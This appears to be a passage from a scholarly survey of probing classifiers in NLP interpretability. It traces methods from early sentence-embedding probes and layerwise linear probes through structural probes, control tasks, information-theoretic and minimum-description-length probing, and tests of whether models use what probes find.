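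Adi and colleagues found the causes of both surprises. The average of many vectors that point in different directions is short. For vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the average of four has length 1/2 and the average of sixteen has length 1/4. Real word vectors are not at right angles, but their averages did get shorter as sentences got longer. When Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, the probe's accuracy at predicting sentence length hardly changed, so the probe was not relying on words typical of long sentences.

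The probe's success at predicting word order came mostly from regularities of English, in which some words usually precede others, so it revealed almost nothing about the sentence vectors. When the researchers retrained the probe without the sentence vector, so that it saw only the two words, its accuracy fell by only about three points. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy fell to chance for the averages but stayed nearly as high as before for the autoencoder.

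They were blunter about failed probes than about successful ones. If they could not train a classifier to predict a property, they wrote, "this property is not encoded in the representation", or at least not in a useful way. That qualification matters because the probe may have been too simple or trained on too few examples.

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues turned earlier probing tests into a standard set of ten tasks in "What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector". Two tasks cover the surface of a sentence (its length and which of 1,000 words it contains), and three cover its structure (the depth of its parse tree, the sequence of its top-level phrases, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped). The other five cover the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is plural, whether the object is plural, whether a noun or verb has been replaced with an odd word, and whether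 two joined clauses have been swapped.

They wrote that success on the tense task means the encoder is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates". But the average of a sentence's word vectors already scored about 89 per cent on tense. "Walked" is a past-tense form wherever it occurs, so the tense can be recovered from a vector that preserves some trace of the words, without analysing the sentence. On the task of detecting swapped neighbouring words, the same average scored about 51 per cent, because swapping two words does not change the average. A high score on that task is much better evidence that an encoder does more than record which words are present.

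### Layer by layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of networks that classify images. They called these classifiers "probes", a name researchers still use, and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places without affecting it. Each probe computes softmax(W h_k + b), where h_k is the activation at layer k, and training adjusts only W and b.

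Their probes had the same task as the network. For ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error was 99 per cent on the raw pixels, 77 per cent about halfway through the network, and 31 per cent at the last layer they probed. It fell at almost every layer in between. Training did not require the error to fall layer by layer, since it rewards only the final output.

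Alain and Bengio explain the result by saying that the layers change the form of the information. Each layer computes its activation from the layer below, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the image than that layer did. But it can make the information easier for a linear probe to use. For example, if two inputs are each 0 or 1 and the label is 1 only when they differ, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right. If we add two hidden units that compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and replace negative values with 0, their sum equals the label. A linear probe on the hidden layer is then always right, although the hidden layer contains no information that the inputs lacked.

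A linear probe's accuracy thus measures how easily a simple classifier can extract a concept, and low accuracy at an early layer does not mean that the concept is absent there. In language models, too, different concepts become easy to extract at different depths. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, summarize several studies in which lower layers best predicted a word's own part of speech, while higher layers best predicted its semantic category or the part of speech of the word it depends on.

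### Probing for a procedure

Most probing studies search for a single property, but Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wanted to know which procedure a network follows (*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, 2017). They trained small recurrent networks, with 15 hidden units, to work out sums such as (8 − (5 − 3)). The network reads one symbol at a time, including brackets, and has to give the answer, here 6, at the end.

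There are at least two ways to do this. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately, and keeps the unfinished results until it needs them. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole sum, and remembers whether the current bracket requires it to add or subtract. In our example, the 3 has two minus signs in front of it and so gets added. The strategies require different numbers in memory along the way:

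| After reading | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| (8 | 8 | 8 |
| (8 − (5 | 5 | 3 |
| (8 − (5 − 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (8 − (5 − 3)) | 6 | 6 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained two probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on the networks' hidden layer. One predicted the intermediate values the recursive strategy would produce, and the other predicted those of the cumulative strategy. The results fitted the cumulative strategy better. That strategy would also explain why the networks could handle sums longer than any in their training, with accuracy falling gradually as the sums got longer.

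Comparing two hypotheses is better than testing for one property. If the hidden layer only kept a record of all the symbols, a strong enough probe could compute either column of the table from it, so both probes would do well. One probe can do much better than the other only if the network has already done part of the computation that its hypothesis describes. For the same reason, Hupkes and colleagues preferred simple probes. They warned that a complex one may be a classifier that "infers features that are not actually used by the network". But even a linear probe can find features the network doesn't use, such as the tense signal in the toy network.

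Like Adi and colleagues, they were confident about what a probe's failure meant, and wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". In 2021, Belinkov found that researchers had interpreted high accuracy in several ways. Some thought it measured the quality of a model's vectors, and others thought it measured how easily the information could be extracted, but they often didn't define such terms.

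### Untrained networks

Alain and Bengio had already found that a probe can do well on a model that has learned nothing, so a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect what a model has learned. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a linear probe on the raw pixels misclassified 8 per cent of the digits, while a probe on the later layers misclassified about 2 per cent, even though the network was untrained and its weights were random. The layers combined the pixels at random and applied a nonlinear function to the results, which gave the linear probe a more varied set of inputs.

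Conneau and colleagues found the same with sentences. They probed recurrent networks for whether a sentence's subject was plural. The accuracy was about 85 per cent for a network with random weights and about 90 per cent for the same kind of network trained to translate into French. Guessing scores 50 per cent, so training accounted for about five of the 40 points above chance. Without the random network for comparison, readers could have credited all 40 points to training.

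Also in 2018, Zhang and Bowman studied the problem in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, using part-of-speech tagging as one of their tasks. Untrained recurrent networks again did strikingly well, but they fell behind the trained ones when the probe had fewer labelled examples. Saphra and Lopez, who cite this work, make the stronger claim that random vectors often do better than any layer of a trained network when the probe has enough examples.

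Their explanation is that the probe memorises words. A random layer scrambles its input but does not destroy it, so "the" and "table" still produce distinct, recognisable vectors. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe with plenty of training examples can learn each word's usual label, and its accuracy then comes from those examples. With few examples, most words are missing from the probe's training data, and it needs vectors in which an unfamiliar noun resembles familiar ones. Training a language model produces such vectors, but a random layer does not. Tony Plate had raised a related worry about Elman's word classes almost thirty years earlier.

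Saphra and Lopez also tested whether probes can track how a model learns. They trained a language model for 50 passes through its text, saved it after each pass, and probed every saved version for the part of speech of the current word. The probe's accuracy stayed roughly the same, although the model's predictions improved and its activations changed considerably. They concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. A narrower conclusion would be that the current word's part of speech is a poor property to probe for, since a probe can infer it from the word's identity, which is available from the start of training.

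After 2018, careful studies reported a probe's accuracy on an untrained network as well as on the trained one. Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy removes what the architecture and the probe can achieve without the model's training, but it does not show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the probe memorising. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to try to measure this memorisation directly.

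### The layers of BERT

ELMo and BERT gave each word a vector that depended on its context, so a probe of that vector could test whether it encoded information about the rest of the sentence. ELMo, released in early 2018, was a recurrent language model that processed text in both directions. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, and its larger version had 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.

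Tenney and colleagues introduced a method for this called edge probing in their 2019 paper *What do you learn from context?* The probe receives only the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. To predict part of speech, it receives the vector for a single word. To predict a grammatical relation, it receives the vectors for two words, such as "dog" and "barked", and should predict that "dog" is the subject of "barked". The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the context must have been put into those vectors by the model. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same probe the model's context-free word embeddings. Contextual vectors improved results greatly on grammatical tasks and much less on tasks about meaning. A version of ELMo with random weights also did better than the context-free embeddings, but by a smaller margin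 than the trained ELMo.

In a second paper from the same year, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick examined where in BERT each property becomes readable. They trained a series of probes for each task. The first probe could use only the embeddings, and each later probe could use one more layer, up to layer 24. Each probe used a weighted average of the layers available to it, with weights learned in training. For part of speech, the score rose from 88.5 with the embeddings alone to 96.7 with all the layers.

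To summarise such a series in one number, they computed the average layer at which the improvement happened. Suppose a score rises from 88 to 92 when the probe gets layer 1, to 94 with layer 2, and then stays the same. The gains are 4 and 2, and the average is (1×4 + 2×2)/6, or about layer 1.3. For the larger BERT, the averages were:

| Task | Average layer |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 |
| Phrases | 3.8 |
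| Names of people, places and organisations | 4.6 |
| Grammatical relations | 5.7 |
| Who did what to whom | 6.5 |
| Relations between named things | 9.4 |
| Which expressions refer to the same thing | 9.5 |
| Finer properties of participants, such as whether they acted on purpose | 9.9 |

Older language software worked in much the same order. It tagged the parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then dealt with meaning, with each stage using the output of the one before. The title "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" suggests that BERT had found this arrangement by itself.

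The evidence for the order is decent, but it doesn't establish that BERT works like a pipeline. The averages show at which layers a probe can read each property, and they would look the same if BERT worked out grammar and meaning independently and grammar took fewer layers. A task also gets a low average if most of its cases depend only on neighbouring words, even if the difficult cases need many more layers. Tenney and colleagues also calculated an average layer for each task from the layer weights of a probe that could use every layer. By that measure, part of speech still came first and shared reference last, at layers 11.7 and 15.8, but the other tasks were bunched between 12.7 and 13.8, and their order changed. They also found individual sentences in which lower layers supported one reading of a word and higher layers supported another, which could not happen in a strict pipeline.

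### The structural probe

A parse tree links the words of a sentence to one another, and a probe that classifies two words at a time can't show whether the model's vectors encode the whole tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) proposed a probe that tests for the whole tree.

In the kind of tree they used, every word except one, the root, depends on another word. In "She gave him old books", the root is the verb "gave". "She", "him" and "books" depend on it, and "old" depends on "books". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "she" and "gave" are at distance 1, "she" and "him" at distance 2, and "she" and "old" at distance 3. These distances determine the tree, since two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

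The structural probe tries to reproduce these distances geometrically. If h_i and h_j are the activations at words i and j, it computes

d(i, j) = |B(h_i − h_j)|²,

where B is a table of weights that turns an activation into a vector of k numbers. So the probe applies the same linear transformation to all the words and measures the squared distance between the results. Training looks for the B that minimises

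Σ (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)|,

where the outer sum runs over the sentences, the inner one over all pairs of words in a sentence, and n is the number of words in it. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating. The activations and the tree distances are fixed, and B is the only thing that changes.

Squaring the distance looks like a detail, but ordinary distances could not work. "She", "him" and "books" are each at distance 1 from "gave" and at distance 2 from one another. For two points at distance 1 from a centre to be 2 apart, they have to lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite one another. With squared distances, we can give each link its own direction, at right angles to all the others:

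| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| gave | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| she | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| him | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| books | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| old | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The squared distance between "she" and "him" is 1 + 1 = 2, and between "she" and "old" it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which match the distances in the tree. The same construction works for any tree. Hewitt and Manning had found that squaring worked better in practice, and Coenen, Reif and colleagues gave this explanation later in 2019, in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*.

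Real distances are never this clean, so Hewitt and Manning read the tree off with a standard algorithm, the minimum spanning tree:

1. List all pairs of words from the smallest predicted distance to the largest.
2. Link the first pair.
3. Go down the list and link each pair, unless the links made so far already connect its two words.
4. Stop when all the words are connected.

Suppose the probe puts "gave" and "she" at a distance of 0.9, "him" and "books" at 1.0, "books" and "old" at 1.1, "gave" and "him" at 1.2, and "gave" and "books" at 1.3. The algorithm makes only the first four links. Three are right, but it links "him" to "books" when it should link "gave" to "books", so the sentence scores 75 per cent.

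The distances do not indicate which word in a linked pair depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe to make the squared length |B h_i|² match the word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root. The word with the smallest value is the predicted root, and each link points from the shallower word to the deeper one.

They trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of hand-parsed newspaper text. The shares of correct links, ignoring their direction, were:

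| Vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None (link each word to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% |
| The same, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most important baseline. Its probe had the same form and learned from the same parsed sentences, so anything a probe can learn about English grammar from its own training data should also be reflected in the baseline's score. The 17-point gap between the baseline and ELMo's first layer must come from what ELMo's recurrent layers learned. Predicting the root gave a similar result, with the depth probe finding it in 90 per cent of sentences using layer 16 of the larger BERT and in 64 per cent using the untrained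 network.

The transformation was also small. B could have had up to 1,024 rows for the larger models, but the scores stopped improving at around 64 to 128. If the probe were building the trees out of unrelated information, we would expect additional rows to help more. The tree fits in a small part of the space, which suggests that the model learned to encode it fairly compactly during training.

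Hewitt and Manning concluded that whole syntax trees are "embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry", and that suitable transformations exist for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines. The difference from the baselines is one of degree, because the untrained network also scored well above the 48.9 per cent of links that can be found without vectors. Even the best model got about one link in six wrong, so "whole trees" is only loosely accurate for a typical sentence.

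Still, this was a stronger finding than earlier probes had produced, because a single linear transformation, B, had to fit every pair of words in every sentence. The finding does not show whether BERT relies on the trees. B is learned in training the probe and is not part of BERT, whose attention layers compare words using their own weights. The probe's scores would be the same whether or not those weights use the same part of the space.

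## What a probe's accuracy measures, 2019–2026

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on the probe and those examples as well as on the model. A large enough probe could reconstruct the whole sentence from the model's vectors and then parse it itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that with enough training data such a probe could learn any task, as long as the vectors preserve the sentence. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials.

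Researchers disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted weaker probes, some wanted stronger ones, and some wanted to replace accuracy with another measure.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure how well a probe could do by memorising words. For parts of speech, the task works as follows.

1. Draw one of the 45 parts of speech at random for each word in the vocabulary, with common parts of speech more likely to come up. "Dog" might become an adverb.
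2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real parts of speech. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Each word's random label is independent of the others, so the probe has to memorise each one separately. The best possible score is the share of words in the test sentences that also occurred in training, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

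Here is a small example with four words:

| Word | Vector | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | noun | noun |
| dog | (1, −1) | noun | verb |
| run | (−1, −1) | verb | noun |
| eat | (−1, 1) | verb | verb |

The first number encodes the part of speech, so a linear probe gets all four real labels right. The control label depends on whether the two numbers are equal, so, as in the earlier example with two inputs, a linear probe can get at most three of the four right. Its selectivity is 100 − 75 = 25 points. A probe with two hidden units can get everything right on both tasks, so its selectivity is 0. Its perfect score on the real labels is no evidence that the vectors group nouns together, because it would have fitted any labels. (As with Köhn's linear probe, the contrast is only informative for a large vocabulary.)

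Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. The extra weights raised accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and accuracy on random labels by 21.6 points. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, probably because a few common words make up much of any text. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also made probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it mostly did not make them more selective.

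Larger probes did better on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the parse tree. A probe with a hidden layer got 92.3 per cent right, while a simpler one that scores each pair of words with a single table of weights got 89.0. In the control version, each word was randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence, and kept that assignment wherever it appeared. The probe with the hidden layer got 93.0 per cent of these right, more than on the real task.

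Selectivity can change the conclusions people draw about a model's layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on an untrained recurrent network. By accuracy alone, the second layer is barely better than the untrained network. But the control scores were 71.2 for the first layer, 65.2 for the second and 75.7 for the untrained network, so words are hardest to identify in the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on that layer therefore relied more on ELMo's encoding of parts of speech. This is plausible, but the control task measures how much a probe can memorise when it has to, and the probe may memorise less when the labels follow a pattern.

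Control tasks are also hard to apply beyond single words, as Belinkov notes, because a random label for each word has no obvious equivalent for whole sentences. Their results may also depend on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model to produce the labels itself. The method got 74 per cent of the random labels right, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the vectors can't contain information about random labels. This assumption is wrong because each random label depends only on the word, so any vector that identifies the word also determines its label.

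### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restraining probes at all. If people want to know how much information the vectors contain about a label, they should estimate the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here T is the label and R is the vector. The entropy H(T) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the label before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) measures how uncertain we remain afterwards. For English parts of speech, H(T) is about 3.61 bits.

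Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit on it. The cross-entropy is the average, over all words, of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the right label. It equals H(T | R) plus an error that is never negative and is zero only for a perfect probe. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT and reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits for English, so the vectors contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the part of speech. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would have given an estimate of only 3.01 bits for the same vectors. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the estimate closest to the truth, however complex the probe is.

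On this view, a probe can't predict labels on new text better than the information in the vectors allows, so asking whether the vectors encode grammar or the probe has learned the task is a false choice. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalising memorisation, since people learning a language memorise words too. They noted that a lookup table would solve a control task as well as anything could, and that control tasks remove the ambiguity of words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

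Pimentel and colleagues also disagreed with Hewitt and Liang about what a large probe's mistakes show. The probe with a hidden layer often mislabeled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining two signals, "name" and "ends in s", that the model represented separately. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe was at least as accurate overall, and that a researcher using a simpler one therefore risks more misreadings.

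However, Pimentel and colleagues also prove an awkward consequence of the mutual-information argument, which is that the labels have exactly the same mutual information with BERT's vectors as with the plain sentence. The proof assumes that BERT never gives exactly the same vector to two words in different sentences or positions, a mild assumption since the possible vectors vastly outnumber the sentences. One could then in principle work out the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain everything the sentence does, and by the data processing inequality they can't contain more.

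A perfect probe measures how well sentences determine the parts of speech of their words, which is a fact about English. An untrained network would generally give the same result as BERT, and so would a reversibly encrypted copy of the text. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe could reveal nothing about the vectors. Their theorem is a good reason to think that most researchers were not trying to measure mutual information.

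The theorem doesn't address how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues urged others to define this precisely. Their own experiments used what they called control functions, which replace each vector with one that contains less information, in this case a static word vector from the program fastText. The resulting drop in mutual information, called the gain, measures what the context adds. In theory, it can't be negative.

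In practice, BERT's gain over static vectors was negative for six of the eleven languages tested on parts of speech. For Turkish, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.23 with the static ones. The paper attributes this to the probes having too little data to extract everything from BERT, which shows how far real probes are from the perfect ones in the theorem. For naming the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language. The largest gain, in English, was 12 per cent of H(T), which the paper considers small. But static vectors left 1.00 bit of uncertainty in English and BERT left 0.45, so the context removed more than half of what remained.

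### Do the two controls agree?

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If we measure selectivity with cross-entropy instead of accuracy, both methods subtract the probe's cross-entropy on a real task from its cross-entropy on a control. The difference estimates the information gained, with an error that depends on how much better the probe fits one task than the other. They showed that the two methods' errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the probe.

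Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do not meet this assumption, because no probe could have scored 92.8 per cent on random labels that were independent of the vectors.

The experiments are weaker support than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by both criteria. The correlation between the rankings was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are low, so a researcher who picks a probe by one criterion could easily choose one that does poorly on the other. Belinkov's review nevertheless describes the two criteria as almost equivalent "both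 theoretically and empirically".

Zhu and Rudzicz also defended Hewitt and Liang's original question. A probe can reach a low cross-entropy because the vectors are rich in information or because the probe fits the task closely, and the cross-entropy alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

### Measuring the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, she can use a probe to shorten the message. But Bob needs the same probe to decode it, so the bits needed to describe the probe count too.

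The online code includes this cost without sending the probe:

1. Alice sends the first few labels without using a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same settings and random numbers, so they get identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
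4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the right labels of the next block.

Suppose there are 40 words and four possible labels, and Alice sends the labels in blocks of 10, 10 and 20. The real labels follow a pattern in the vectors, so the probe learns them quickly, while the random labels of a control task take longer:

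| Block | Real labels | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 words, no probe | 10 × 2 = 20 bits | 10 × 2 = 20 bits |
| Next 10 words | p = 0.5, 10 bits | p = 0.25, 20 bits |
| Last 20 words | p = 0.93, about 2 bits | p = 0.5, 20 bits |
| Total | 32 bits | 60 bits |

Without a probe, both messages would take 80 bits. A probe trained on all 40 words might be equally accurate on both sets of labels, but the code for the real labels would still be shorter because the probe needed fewer examples to learn them.

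Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending all the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. The results were:

| Vectors | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
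| ELMo, first layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

With the context-free embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but the code was always shorter for the real ones. Code length also separated ELMo's two layers consistently, whereas their order by accuracy could change with the probe's random seed.

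In a second code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and training removes hidden units whose weights take more bits to send than they save on the labels. On ELMo's first layer, the inputs to the probe's three layers of weights shrank from 1,024, 1,000 and 1,000 numbers to 664, 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 824, 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar results, so needing few examples and needing a small probe seem to reflect the same regularity in the vectors.

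Description length also makes the effect of training easier to see. In another set of tasks, probes for parts of speech were 97.8 per cent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 per cent accurate on a version with random weights above the embeddings, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For phrase types, the description length was 570 kilobits with the trained layer and 1,081 with random weights, only slightly less than the 1,149 for the embeddings alone.

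This measure comes closer to what most researchers want from a probe than either accuracy or mutual information. It still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained, and what is easy for a newly trained probe to extract may differ from what is easy for the rest of the model to extract. There is some evidence that the two are connected, though. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that the easier a property was to extract by this measure, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it.

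A related proposal is to train many probes, from very simple to very complex, and report the best accuracy at each level of complexity. Pimentel and several colleagues were the main defenders of complex probes, but they came to value simple ones too and argued for this approach in a second paper in 2020. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) then built a probe that switches off some of the model's own weights instead of adding a new network on top. According to Belinkov, it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than a probe with hidden layers.

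All these comparisons need enough data to detect small differences. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) recommend running a small pilot study and using the observed difference to calculate how many examples the full study needs. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. Selectivity needs more data than accuracy because it combines the errors of two measurements. The formula is only a rule of thumb, because Zhu, Wang and colleagues miscount the possible probes. For a probe with D + 1 weights, each with 2³² possible values, they count 2³² × (D + 1) instead of (2³²)ᴰ⁺¹. In their case studies, tests using the recommended sizes still had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

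### A property that the task doesn't need

A model may not need the property a probe finds, even if none of the probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless for a model's task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They took a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help a model trained on these pairs, because it never varies. They made similar sets in which all subjects or all objects were singular, and compared each with an ordinary sample of the same size.

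They then probed the trained models for the property, using new sentences in which it did vary. To rule out memorised words, they made sure that the words carrying the property in the test sentences had not appeared in the probe's training data. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, the results were:

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property is constant |
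|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. The probes found the property almost equally well whether or not it could help with the task, so their accuracy does not indicate whether it could.

Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the networks on the full collection with random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. The GloVe vectors already distinguished "walks" from "walked" before the networks were trained on sentence pairs, and the new task did not require the networks to discard the difference. In separate experiments with artificial data, networks encoded even properties that varied as random noise, and probes recovered them at levels well above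 chance.

The properties were not held perfectly constant. The sorting rules agreed with the probing task's own tense labels only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. These are unlikely to explain the result, because accuracy was the same with and without the restriction. The experiment shows only that a probe can't determine whether an ordinary model uses tense.

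### Probing with nonsense words

A probe may also rely on a property other than the one it is named for. In ordinary text, the meanings of words give clues to the grammar. Someone who sees "dog", "chased" and "cats" can guess which is the subject without looking at the word order. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removed these clues by replacing words with invented ones of the same grammatical form, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". "The dog chased the cats" might become "The plawn crinted the smeaves", which has the same parse tree, so a probe that has learned to extract syntax should do equally well on both.

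They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones, using BERT, a BERT variant called RoBERTa, and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. The first probe was trained to find the correct links in the tree. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The second was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, scored by the correlation between its predicted distances and the true ones. For BERT, its lead over a baseline that returns the most common tree for a sentence of that length fell from 0.078 to 0.037. For RoBERTa, the lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

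These baselines do well partly because the probes have an easy version of the task. There are only 125 ways to link five words into a tree, and some are much more common than others. If the probe also had to give each link a direction and one of 36 grammatical labels, there would be about a billion possibilities.

The result shows that earlier scores overstated how much syntax the probes had isolated, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on meaningful sentences, so they may have relied on meaning even if the models also encoded purely grammatical information. Training the probes on nonsense sentences would be a fairer test, but there were not enough invented words to do so. The models had also never seen the invented words, so they may have processed the nonsense sentences less well than ordinary ones.

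### Controls in recent studies

Control tasks are now a standard part of probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives them their own section. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used Hewitt and Liang's random labels for parts of speech almost unchanged.

Other studies have adapted the method to test for different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels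 among the activations at each position. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a successful activation above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than the shuffled control by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so they had learned more than the position.

Surface differences are harder to control when the probe compares two separate collections of text. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studied whether a probe can detect that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe learns to distinguish the model's activations on suspect questions from its activations on questions it can't have seen. But if the unseen questions are newer, they also differ in topic and style. Das and colleagues had shown that a classifier with no access to the model can separate some widely used collections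 like these, so a probe's accuracy on them may not reflect the model's memory at all.

Braun therefore measured how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracted an estimate of the change that surface differences alone would produce. He then repeatedly shuffled the labels of the two sets and retrained the probe to see how large a result chance could produce. The method worked on simulated activations. On real models, the correction was largest where the texts differed most, and it varied more between random splits of the data than the shuffled results did. One comparison had a p-value of 0.0075, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 1% of the time. When Braun included the uncertainty of the correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and he reported no evidence of contamination. The preprint has a single author and tests only a few small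 models, but most probing studies that subtract a baseline treat the baseline as exact.

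## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds, 2018–2026

A researcher trains a probe on a model's saved activations without using the model's own predictions. Belinkov regards this separation as a main limitation of probing. In 2018, researchers began to overcome it by using probes to decide how to intervene in a running model, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls causal probing.

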